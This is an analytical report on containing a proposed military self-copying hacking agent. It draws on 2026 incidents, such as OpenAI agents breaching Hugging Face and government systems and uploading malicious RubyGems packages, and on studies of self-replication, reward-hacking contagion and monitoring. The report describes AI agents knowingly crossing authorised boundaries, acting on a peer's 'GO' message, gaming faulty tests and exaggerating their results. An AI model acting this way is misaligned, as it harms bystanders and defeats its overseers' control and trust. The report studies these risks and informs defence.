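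Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, whose agents left their assigned environment, reached the internet and shared discoveries on an improvised message board. Some then looked for answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. The Jerusalem Post reported that outside investigators counted more than 700 agents involved.

Tasks that the agents could not solve seem to have been an important cause of the breach. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the test would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not, so continuing the attack could not have improved their scores.

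An ECHOTRIBBLE agent could also face an impossible task. For example, if the opponent had already switched off the target, the agent might keep searching instead of deleting itself. OpenAI found that some agents took bigger risks the longer they worked on a problem.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained some private data and copied part of it into a public dataset. Hugging Face said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that the intruder had accessed "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". The company had found no sign of changes to its public models, but was still checking whether the breach affected customer or partner data. The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another AI cloud company, and later took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

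The legal consequences are unsettled. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A coalition of US states sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency and accountability. In a lawsuit covered by Bot Mutiny, a nonprofit alleges that the breach violated California's hacking law. Such laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended. It is unclear how a court would apply them when the agents recognised a boundary that their developer did not know they were crossing.

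### Whether the agents knew

OpenAI published extracts from the agents' reasoning, the text a model produces while it works out what to do. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and that the service was unrelated to its task, but went ahead because it might find a solution there. Reasoning text is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but this extract shows that the agent could tell the attack was probably unauthorized, so Krueger's word "knowingly" is fair in this case.

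Another agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. It resumed after a second agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation, although neither agent had the authority to give it. If ECHOTRIBBLE's copies could exchange messages inside a network, a mistaken message from one might lead another to resume after it had stopped out of caution. An opponent who learned to imitate the messages could exploit this too.

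Other agents behaved better. Some read the message board, recognised that the others were hacking real systems, and left. A few even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Because agents in the same tests could reach opposite decisions, it is hard to predict what any one copy would do. A test in which an agent respects a boundary is therefore only moderately reassuring, because another copy might cross it.

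### Three searches for public information

In the other three cases the agents apparently had no order to hack anything. They seem to have been looking up facts.

On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website that publishes civil rights data about schools. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) matched the requests to a question in a Google benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models. The question was which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students who reported race-related bullying. While searching, the agents made one crude attempt to get past the site's normal filters. It failed, and a department spokesperson said officials had seen no effect on their services.

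The evidence that OpenAI ran these agents is good but circumstantial. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag that began with "oai", and nearly all of those matched the benchmark question. *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* (Bacon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that some of its agents probed government sites. OpenAI's confirmation in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) concerned public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Cable and colleagues also found failed attacks on Canada's national archive, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

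The intrusion in Australia happened on 18 June, a day after the attempt on the Education Department. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that handles Medicare and welfare payments, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had accessed public and non-public files, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026).

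Accounts differ on how sensitive the system was. Egypt Independent's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026), a CNN story, called it a "national healthcare database", which might suggest it held patients' records. The Jakarta Post described a health statistics service, which fits the agent's task better. In late September officials were still investigating what the agent had accessed and whether it had affected other systems, so the damage may have been greater than first reported.

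The RubyGems incident did more visible harm. Programmers use RubyGems to share packages of Ruby code. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages on 11 May. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the total for May at more than 2,000.

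The agents ran code on a related documentation site and tried to steal keys to RubyGems users' accounts. Nobody has established whether they got any. RubyGems stopped registering new users while its security team dealt with the attack, which the team said had taken "hours". Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, noted that many of the packages collected public information from British government websites. One agent had labelled its own program "malicious" in a code comment.

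Of these cases, RubyGems also most resembles the problem of shared infrastructure. A programmer who installs a package runs somebody else's code, so a malicious package can reach computers that its author never contacted. There is no public sign that this happened on a large scale. But an agent that used a software library as a convenient route to its target could expose many people who had no connection with its task, as M.E.Doc's updates exposed companies to NotPetya.

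The link to OpenAI is an inference here too, because Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and did not have the agents' reasoning. Many packages contained "oai" in a name or address, and the files they sought resembled those in an earlier incident that OpenAI had confirmed. OpenAI was still investigating the report in mid-September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

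### How long it took to find out

| Incident | Attack | How the link to OpenAI emerged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July | 10 days |
| Australia | 18 June | The prime minister announced it on 23 September | 97 days |
| Education Department | 17 June | Researchers told the department on 25 September | 100 days |
| RubyGems | 11 May | Researchers published their report on 11 September | 123 days |

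Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 20 July staff connected it to the attack on Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In late May, about seven weeks before the alarm, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet, but the people who later handled the problem did not grasp what this meant. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed one of OpenAI's internal services. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents set up another message board within days.

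OpenAI owned the computers where the agents started and could read the agents' reasoning, but it didn't notice the breach for more than a week. An operator who rarely hears from an agent in someone else's network would probably take longer to notice one.

The Australian case shows that victims may have to rely on the operator to tell them about an intrusion. Bot Mutiny's headline on the case indicates that Australia found out from an email. Albanese called the delay unacceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). OpenAI had a reason to come forward, since it would look worse if someone else revealed the intrusion. An army that had disrupted a foreign hospital by mistake might have strong reasons to keep quiet, because a warning could reveal the operation.

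### Agents that did have orders to attack

Two sets of tests in 2026 resemble a military order more closely than the four incidents do. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, told agents to act as security experts, break into three connected practice networks and retrieve a hidden answer. The institute specified which networks were permitted and named several systems as off limits. The agents also had internet access. OpenAI later disclosed that the institute had found 19 events in which agents went beyond what was permitted. Two involved an OpenAI model and 17 involved models from another company.

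In the other set of tests, a series of hacking exercises, Anthropic's Claude broke into three real companies after an error left it with internet access, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*. Anthropic said Claude had mistaken every system it could reach for part of the exercise. In one case, Claude identified the systems as real and stopped.

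This mistake is particularly relevant because the Army's June slide seems to rest on a similar assumption about the devices on a laptop's network. An agent that starts with that assumption could mistake a bystander's system for an authorized target and attack it. Clearer instructions would probably have helped Claude, but they would not have been enough in the British tests, where the agents had a written list of what to leave alone.

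In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty targets around the world. According to Just Security, the group got around the model's safeguards and built its own scaffolding for it. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, estimated that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work by themselves, meaning hands-on tasks such as exploring networks, finding ways in and sorting through stolen data. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) also cites this figure.

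People chose the targets. Anthropic says they also stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for instance to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in, and to decide which data to take. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its results. It sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. A false claim mostly wastes time in an espionage operation, but an ECHOTRIBBLE agent might wrongly conclude that it had found its target and disable the machine, or that it had finished and delete itself, with nobody in a position to check.

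There is no public sign that the agents in this campaign attacked organisations that the group had not chosen. This is some evidence that a state can direct agents at particular targets, and it is stronger for coming from a real operation for a hostile government. But people still made the main decisions in this campaign, and they may not do so in the Army's operations, because the Army wants "minimal human oversight". The agents also ran through Anthropic's service, so the company could detect them and ban the accounts. No outside company could do this if an Army agent carried its own model into a closed network.

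### How well these cases match ECHOTRIBBLE

Most of the differences that favour the Army concern preparation. OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on tests that some of them could not pass, and the company had left out protections that its customers' agents normally have. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and scaffolding of its public product, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. This supports William Marcellino's point that scaffolding matters. For example, if an agent crossed a boundary in one run out of ten without those additions, a hundredfold drop would reduce that to one in a thousand.

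The Army could not simply adopt those protections, because commercial safeguards are partly meant to stop models from hacking, and ECHOTRIBBLE's purpose is to hack. The British testers switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the Army or its vendor would presumably have to do something similar. In this respect, the tests resemble ECHOTRIBBLE more closely than ordinary chatbot use does. The Army could still keep the restrictions on where an agent may act while removing those on hacking.

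Monitoring is harder to apply to an agent that hides and seldom reports. OpenAI found that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But somebody has to receive that reasoning while the agent is working, and a hidden agent cannot send its operators a continuous record. A monitor inside the agent's own software might be able to stop it.

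The Hugging Face breach did not cause major damage, as Pearl said, but none of the agents in the four incidents had been told to disable anything. An agent that got into the Australian portal looking for data on medicine spending could leave it running, while an ECHOTRIBBLE agent that mistook the portal for a target might shut it down. Even without being told to, OpenAI's agents crashed one of the company's own services by overusing it.

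The agents repeatedly pursued a goal past a boundary, often when the permitted methods had not worked. Pearl's comparison of rogue agents to complex systems that fail unpredictably fits some of the evidence. It would have been hard to predict that a question about school counsellors could lead to an attempted hack, or that agents would spend days pursuing an answer they already had. But engineers can test whether agents cross boundaries when permitted methods fail, which makes the problem more manageable than a fault that could take any form. It is also worrying in a weapon, because an opponent's defences are meant to make the permitted methods fail.

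None of the four incidents is known to have involved agents copying themselves onto other people's computers. OpenAI itself had started the hundreds of agents that took part in the Hugging Face breach. Those agents passed information and bad habits to one another. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an agent may attack the wrong system, but they are a poor guide to how far a self-copying agent would spread.

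### The limits of incident reports

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the companies have not published the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. More than 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI's public summary does not give the total number it ran in comparable tests. If it ran 7,000, about 10% took part, but if it ran 700,000, the share was about 0.1%. The company also did not give the original rate for its hundredfold improvement, so nobody can calculate the current rate from that figure either.

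The known cases are also a biased sample, because companies decide what to disclose. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI said nothing for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers then identified other websites where OpenAI's agents seemed to have acted without permission. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had either failed to find the RubyGems attack in its own records or had known about it and not told RubyGems. Either explanation gives reason to doubt that the public list is complete.

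OpenAI may look worse than its competitors partly because its agents were easier to trace. Researchers found many of them through the "oai" labels and through public archives that had stored their requests. Another company's unlabeled agents could have done the same things unnoticed. In the British tests, 17 of the 19 breaches of scope involved the other company's models, which suggests the problem is not OpenAI's alone.

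Outside investigators have had only partial access. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face breach. That excluded the missed signs in May and June and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. METR (2026) and Redwood had more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 full transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and they described those agents as often unreliable. Their data also excluded a small part of the activity, and OpenAI withheld some figures.

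OpenAI has locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach and is training newer ones to stop safely when a task is impossible. The newer models may respect boundaries more often, but when they don't, they will be better at getting past them. Army Cyber Command has avoided the most capable commercial models for its existing agents. If ECHOTRIBBLE's vendor does the same, its agents may be less able than OpenAI's were to break into unexpected places, but also less likely to recognise when they have done so.

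## What experiments show about agents that spread and copy themselves

Researchers count every attempt in controlled tests, so they can report failure rates, which incident reports lack. These tests show that the best AI agents can now take over a small company network without help, and that some can copy an entire AI model onto a computer they have broken into. The tests show much less about whether an agent would leave a bystander's computer alone, because researchers mostly designed them to measure skill at attacking.

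### Moving through a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to attack on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May 2026 AISI reported that a later version had finished it in 6 of 10. The later version also solved another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment, including at water utilities.

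Both networks were easy targets. AISI described them as small and undefended, and it started the agents inside them.

Zero Energy, the institute's newest range, was much harder. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both of those OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. With only 12 runs, one can be 95% confident only that GPT-6.2 Astra would fail less than about 22% of the time.

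GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five-hour run reported in headlines was its best. According to Constantin, the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This makes such an agent harder to contain, because its developer can't list the computers it might break into without knowing what methods it might use.

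Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, so it was probably better protected than many of the small organisations that Hyrum Anderson worried about. An agent that can get through it could probably also get into a clinic's network, whether on purpose or by mistake. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's design, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

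Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits that AISI acknowledged. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The setup error matters less for ECHOTRIBBLE than it would for a criminal, because in the Army's published example somebody has already loaded the software onto a laptop inside the network.

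The agents had no internet access, so the test could not show whether they would have stayed inside the range. AISI's July tests are more informative because agents did have internet access. The 19 breaches of scope there came from 122 attempts, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quoted. At most about 16% of attempts therefore went out of bounds, since some may have included several breaches. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, but the rate is high for agents that had a list of what to leave alone.

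In a separate test, the defence contractor Booz Allen scored models using traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than the models' own claims, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. This was a sensible precaution because Claude had exaggerated its results in the 2025 espionage campaign. With a stolen employee login, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt. Without one, it was the only model that broke in from outside. If logins help this much, an agent that collects them as it spreads, as NotPetya did, would break into later computers more easily than the first.

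Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built an agent closer to the Army's example. After a break-in, a USB device started the agent on a computer. The agent then explored, copied data out and spread to other machines without human help. One engineer built the system in a week, and each operation cost less than $1. Palisade's summary gives no number of trials or success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the agent is.

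An agent can move through a network without copying itself. It can stay where it started and send commands to each machine it breaks into. This only works while it is connected to those machines, which may be one reason the Army wants copies that can work alone.

### Copying a whole model

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing them on another computer and staying there. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, though the models had many of these skills.

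Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade noted in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. But the measure allowed ten tries, and a model that succeeds on only 7% of single tries would reach 52% that way. RepliBench also did not require a model to do all the steps in a row. Air and colleagues cite AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* for a rise in measured replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

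AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to. That is reassuring about chatbots but has little bearing on ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would copy themselves on the Army's orders.

In their own study, published in May 2026, Air and colleagues combined the steps. Each agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy onto it a whole model and the software the model needed to act as an agent, and get the copy running. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. The companies that make Claude and GPT keep those models' weights on their own servers, so the agents built on them instead copied a model from Qwen, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download.

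| Model that did the work | Model it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so only 7% of all its runs produced a working copy. The rates without refusals are more relevant here, because a vendor would presumably remove an Army agent's tendency to refuse.

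The copies could also copy themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a computer in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached one in India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the demonstration.

That chain should not be taken as typical. In more systematic tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had one try and the tries were independent, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. The steps exploited different weaknesses, so the decline doesn't prove that copies get worse. Many of the failures came from slow transfers or from the agent running out of working memory, which better scaffolding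 could probably fix.

The servers were also unusually easy to take over. Each had one simple weakness, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. Each agent also had the name of its target machine. Outside experts told Live Science, for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that criminals who use agents deliberately are a bigger concern than models that get out of control. An army would also use agents deliberately.

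However, the models in the table are already old. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between versions released in May 2025 and February 2026. The models that solved Zero Energy are newer still, and would probably be better at breaking in than any of those tested.

### What a light agent could carry

Nearly all of an agent's size comes from its model. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and would need more than two and a half hours to cross a 100-megabit office connection. The program around the model, with its instructions and tools, can be much smaller. A 10-megabyte program would cross the same connection in under a second.

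The receiving computer also has to be able to run the model. Qwen3.5-122B needed two data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needed one, though Air and colleagues think a top consumer graphics card could run it. Its weights would take up about 26 gigabytes if stored at the same precision as the larger model's. An iPad like the one in the Army's example and most office PCs could not run either model as the researchers set them up.

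For ECHOTRIBBLE, "copying itself" could therefore mean several things. Each copy might be a small program that sends queries to a large model elsewhere. Such a program could spread to almost any device, and the operator could switch off the model to stop every copy from using it to make decisions. But this design would not suit an air-gapped system or an agent that has to avoid detection.

If each copy carried its own model instead, it could work behind an air gap without depending on anyone, and defenders would have no single machine to switch off. But a large model could spread only to the few computers with suitable hardware, and defenders might notice the transfer or the sudden load on the graphics processors. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory is probably the shortage of such machines and the difficulty of finding ones that an agent can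 break into.

A compromise would be to install one large model on a powerful computer inside the closed network and let small copies on other devices consult it. This seems the most plausible way to meet the Army's requirements if the network has such a computer. It could also help contain the agents, since a copy carried out of the network on a laptop would lose its connection to the model. Depending on how the vendor built it, that copy might then stop or keep running whatever ordinary code it had.

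The vendor could also use a model small enough to run on an ordinary PC. Such an agent could spread widely without outside help, but would probably have the worst judgement of all these designs. That combination is bad for bystanders, and the Army's requirements for light, self-sufficient agents favour this design.

A model that runs offline can be fairly up to date. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. However, the best open models are generally far too large for a light agent, and AISI cautioned that its finding cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

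### Whether bad conduct passes between agents

If one copy attacked the wrong system, others might follow its example. In the largest relevant study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 16,000 of them used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

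Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents were instructed not to cheat and to report the problem if they could not finish. Cheating meant writing code specifically to pass the faulty test. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

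Neighbours may have faced the same temptation, so the 44% and 2% alone do not prove that agents copied each other. Vaid found better evidence of cause in other experiments that changed only what the agents could see. Seeing one example of a teammate's cheat marked as accepted raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1. Rejecting the cheat did not fully solve the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

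The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds.

In one experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the normal rate. This suggests that an ECHOTRIBBLE copy that started with a clean memory would pick up fewer bad habits than one that inherited its parent's full memory. But the clean copy would also lack useful information, such as which computers to avoid, unless the vendor passed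 that on separately.

Cheating also spread among 100 agents that Google DeepMind researchers had set to prove mathematical statements. One agent found a way to fool the automatic checker. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones and copied them, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Cheating may have spread in a similar way among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that those agents may have found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

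These experiments are only indirect evidence about attacks on the wrong target. Cheating on a programming test has no obvious victim, and a model that copies a shortcut might still refuse to copy an attack on a hospital. Vaid's agents also had no honest way to pass when a teammate's cheat showed them a method that worked, whereas an Army agent would often have a legitimate way to do its job.

However, an opponent's defences could block every permitted route. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, though none of them had seen anyone cheat. If ECHOTRIBBLE's copies shared their results, a record of failed attempts on military computers could make the next copy more willing to try a civilian one. Copies that never communicated could not influence one another in this way, but they would still have the same blind spots because they share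 one model.

### What the test networks leave out

AISI's published ranges have had nobody defending them in real time, and in April the institute noted that agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real security team would catch some agents early, which would limit their spread, but it could also cause an agent to change route and enter a supplier's network. AISI plans to add active monitoring and incident response, which would show how often defenders stop an agent. To measure how often defenders divert an agent into another network, AISI would also have to include other networks that the agent could enter.

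The people who build a range also know every device in it. Real networks contain equipment that the attacker has never seen, such as the MRI scanners running old Windows software that WannaCry reached in English hospitals. Some old equipment stops working when unfamiliar software just tries to connect to it, so an agent could cause an outage before it had identified the device.

The most important omission from these experiments is probably neighbouring civilian networks. In an ordinary range, every machine belongs to the exercise, and an agent faces no penalty for attacking one it did not need. Researchers could add a fictional clinic that shares a supplier with the target, tell the agent to leave it alone, and count how often the agent enters it or shuts something down. They could then block the permitted routes and count again. The Army could run this test on ECHOTRIBBLE before using it,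 and would learn more about civilian spillover than from another perfect score on Zero Energy.

The tests are also short. At the median time of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs add up to less than eight days of operation. If an agent made a serious mistake once every 200 days on average, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing one in those 12 runs, but a hundred copies left alone for a month would make about 15.

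## How spread can be limited and where the limits fail

The Army has not published a plan for containing ECHOTRIBBLE's agents, so outsiders can only assess what such a plan could achieve. Two recent works, which appeared before the Army presented the project in June 2026, argue that military hacking agents would be hard to contain. One is mainly about copies that defenders cannot find, and the other is mainly about operators losing control of their own weapon.

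### Agents that nobody can fully remove

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) likens an armed robot getting out of control to an industrial accident, because the robot eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software doesn't need fuel or ammunition, and it can copy itself.

They expect governments to build hacking agents soon and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services is a powerful means of coercion. Competition would push governments to use the agents before testing was finished. If an agent then got out of control and spread copies across many networks, defenders would have to find every copy. The agent could also split its AI model into pieces, run them on different machines and keep spares to replace any piece that was removed.

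Dubber and Lazar argue about how bad the outcome could be, but they don't estimate how likely it is. They define catastrophic risks as events of "low or unknown probability" with enormous losses. Their argument is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show that any particular agent would escape.

The self-repairing network is probably the weakest step. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a model split across distant machines would be slow and harder to hide, because its pieces have to exchange data. They consider this an engineering problem that a rich state could solve within a few years. But the design would suit ECHOTRIBBLE badly, because the Army wants agents that send few messages and can work behind an air gap, where pieces of a model on outside machines would be useless.

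A state would also have to decide to build such a network, or at least fail to prevent it. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent might start copying itself without being told to, but AISI had seen no model try this. The Army plans to build self-copying agents, but it could build in limits on the copying. Dubber and Lazar say little about such limits.

Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that agents would be too brittle to work because they might stall or mistake harmless traffic for a target. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, since data travels in standard formats with labels, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. This is a good answer to doubts about whether an agent could spread. But the labels contain details such as the sender's address and the type of traffic, and they don't show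 whether a machine belongs to a clinic. An agent that mistakes harmless systems for targets is also dangerous to bystanders, even if it is a poor weapon.

Defenders might notice the large transfers needed to copy a model, but a copy could plausibly go undetected in a poorly monitored network. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes from companies such as Anthem and AT&T that nobody detected in time. The largest model in Palisade's replication tests was smaller, at about 119 gigabytes.

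The paper also says that in 2025 agents could not yet reliably decide what to do once inside a network. Agents have since become considerably better at this, as shown by the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

Most of the paper's recommendations are for governments and possible victims. Governments should not give such agents to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the dangers before releasing hacking models. Infrastructure operators should divide their networks so that an intruder in a water plant cannot reach the power grid, and should keep manual controls and paper records. These measures would help a hospital no matter who released the agent, but many hospitals and utilities cannot afford them.

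In an older War on the Rocks essay, a writer who had studied the aftermath of major incidents with the computer scientist Tyler Moore suggested that fears about the unintended consequences of cyberattacks may be exaggerated and that the effects may be temporary. The essay was about the security of the internet as a whole, and the internet did survive NotPetya, which is some evidence against a lasting catastrophe. That evidence is less relevant to civilian spillover, because even a temporary outage can delay a cancer diagnosis.

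### When operators lose control

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published a report in 2026 on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. IAPS defines these as AI systems that could do, without supervision, at least what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. It regards such an agent as a new kind of weapon that would also become a new kind of attacker if its operators could no longer direct it or shut it down.

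The report describes three ways this could happen. An agent might depart from its operators' goals, an enemy might take it over, or several agents might interact in ways that nobody foresaw. In the report's example of the first, which is close to the fears about ECHOTRIBBLE, an agent meant to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, written by a colleague of the report's authors in August 2026, calls that summer's break-ins "warning shots" and real-world evidence of the first and third problems. The Hugging Face breach, in which agents encouraged one another over a message board, fits both.

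IAPS is less confident than Dubber and Lazar that a runaway agent would last long. To survive, it would need a supply of computing power, and it would have to keep pursuing the same aims and withstand attempts to shut it down. IAPS thinks early agents would probably fail to do so, and even later ones might end up as "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that defenders could keep in check. But an agent that was out of control for only a few minutes could still do serious harm, such as stopping a water utility's pumps.

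The IAPS report cites Stuxnet and NotPetya as operations that went beyond their intended scope, but neither is a clear case of operators losing control of a weapon they had seriously tried to contain. Stuxnet probably left Natanz by design, and NotPetya's makers seem to have made little effort to limit its spread.

IAPS suggests 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents become feasible, which also looks too late. In what it calls a naive extrapolation, IAPS starts with hacking tasks that take a person 1 hour 20 minutes, which AI could complete half the time in about mid-2025, and assumes that this length doubles every eight months. On that trend, the length would reach about 3.3 hours by May 2026. That month, AISI reported that Claude Mythos had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at AISI's 20-hour range. That is far above the trend, although one undefended range is not a broad test.

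For states that go ahead anyway, IAPS recommends several layers of safeguards. One is a separate AI monitor, built into the agent's software, that can shut the agent down. IAPS wants automatic shutdown systems to stop the agent when in doubt. It admits that many of these methods are immature, and that technical safeguards alone probably won't be enough for a system built to defeat security measures.

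### A worked example: hitting the wrong targets

The figures in this example are invented. They illustrate a calculation and are not estimates for ECHOTRIBBLE.

Suppose an agent's copies examine N devices, of which T are real targets. Let s be the share of real targets that the target check flags correctly, and f the share of other devices that it flags by mistake. If the payload runs on every flagged device, it hits an average of s × T real targets and f × (N − T) other devices.

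Suppose 5 of 20,000 devices are real targets, and the check recognizes 99% of targets (s = 0.99) and mistakes only 0.1% of other devices for targets (f = 0.001). It would flag about 5 targets (0.99 × 5) and about 20 bystanders (0.001 × 19,995), so about 80% of the devices it flagged would be bystanders.

This happens even though the check gives the right answer for 99.9% of devices, because bystanders outnumber targets by about 4,000 to one. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease and most positive results are false.

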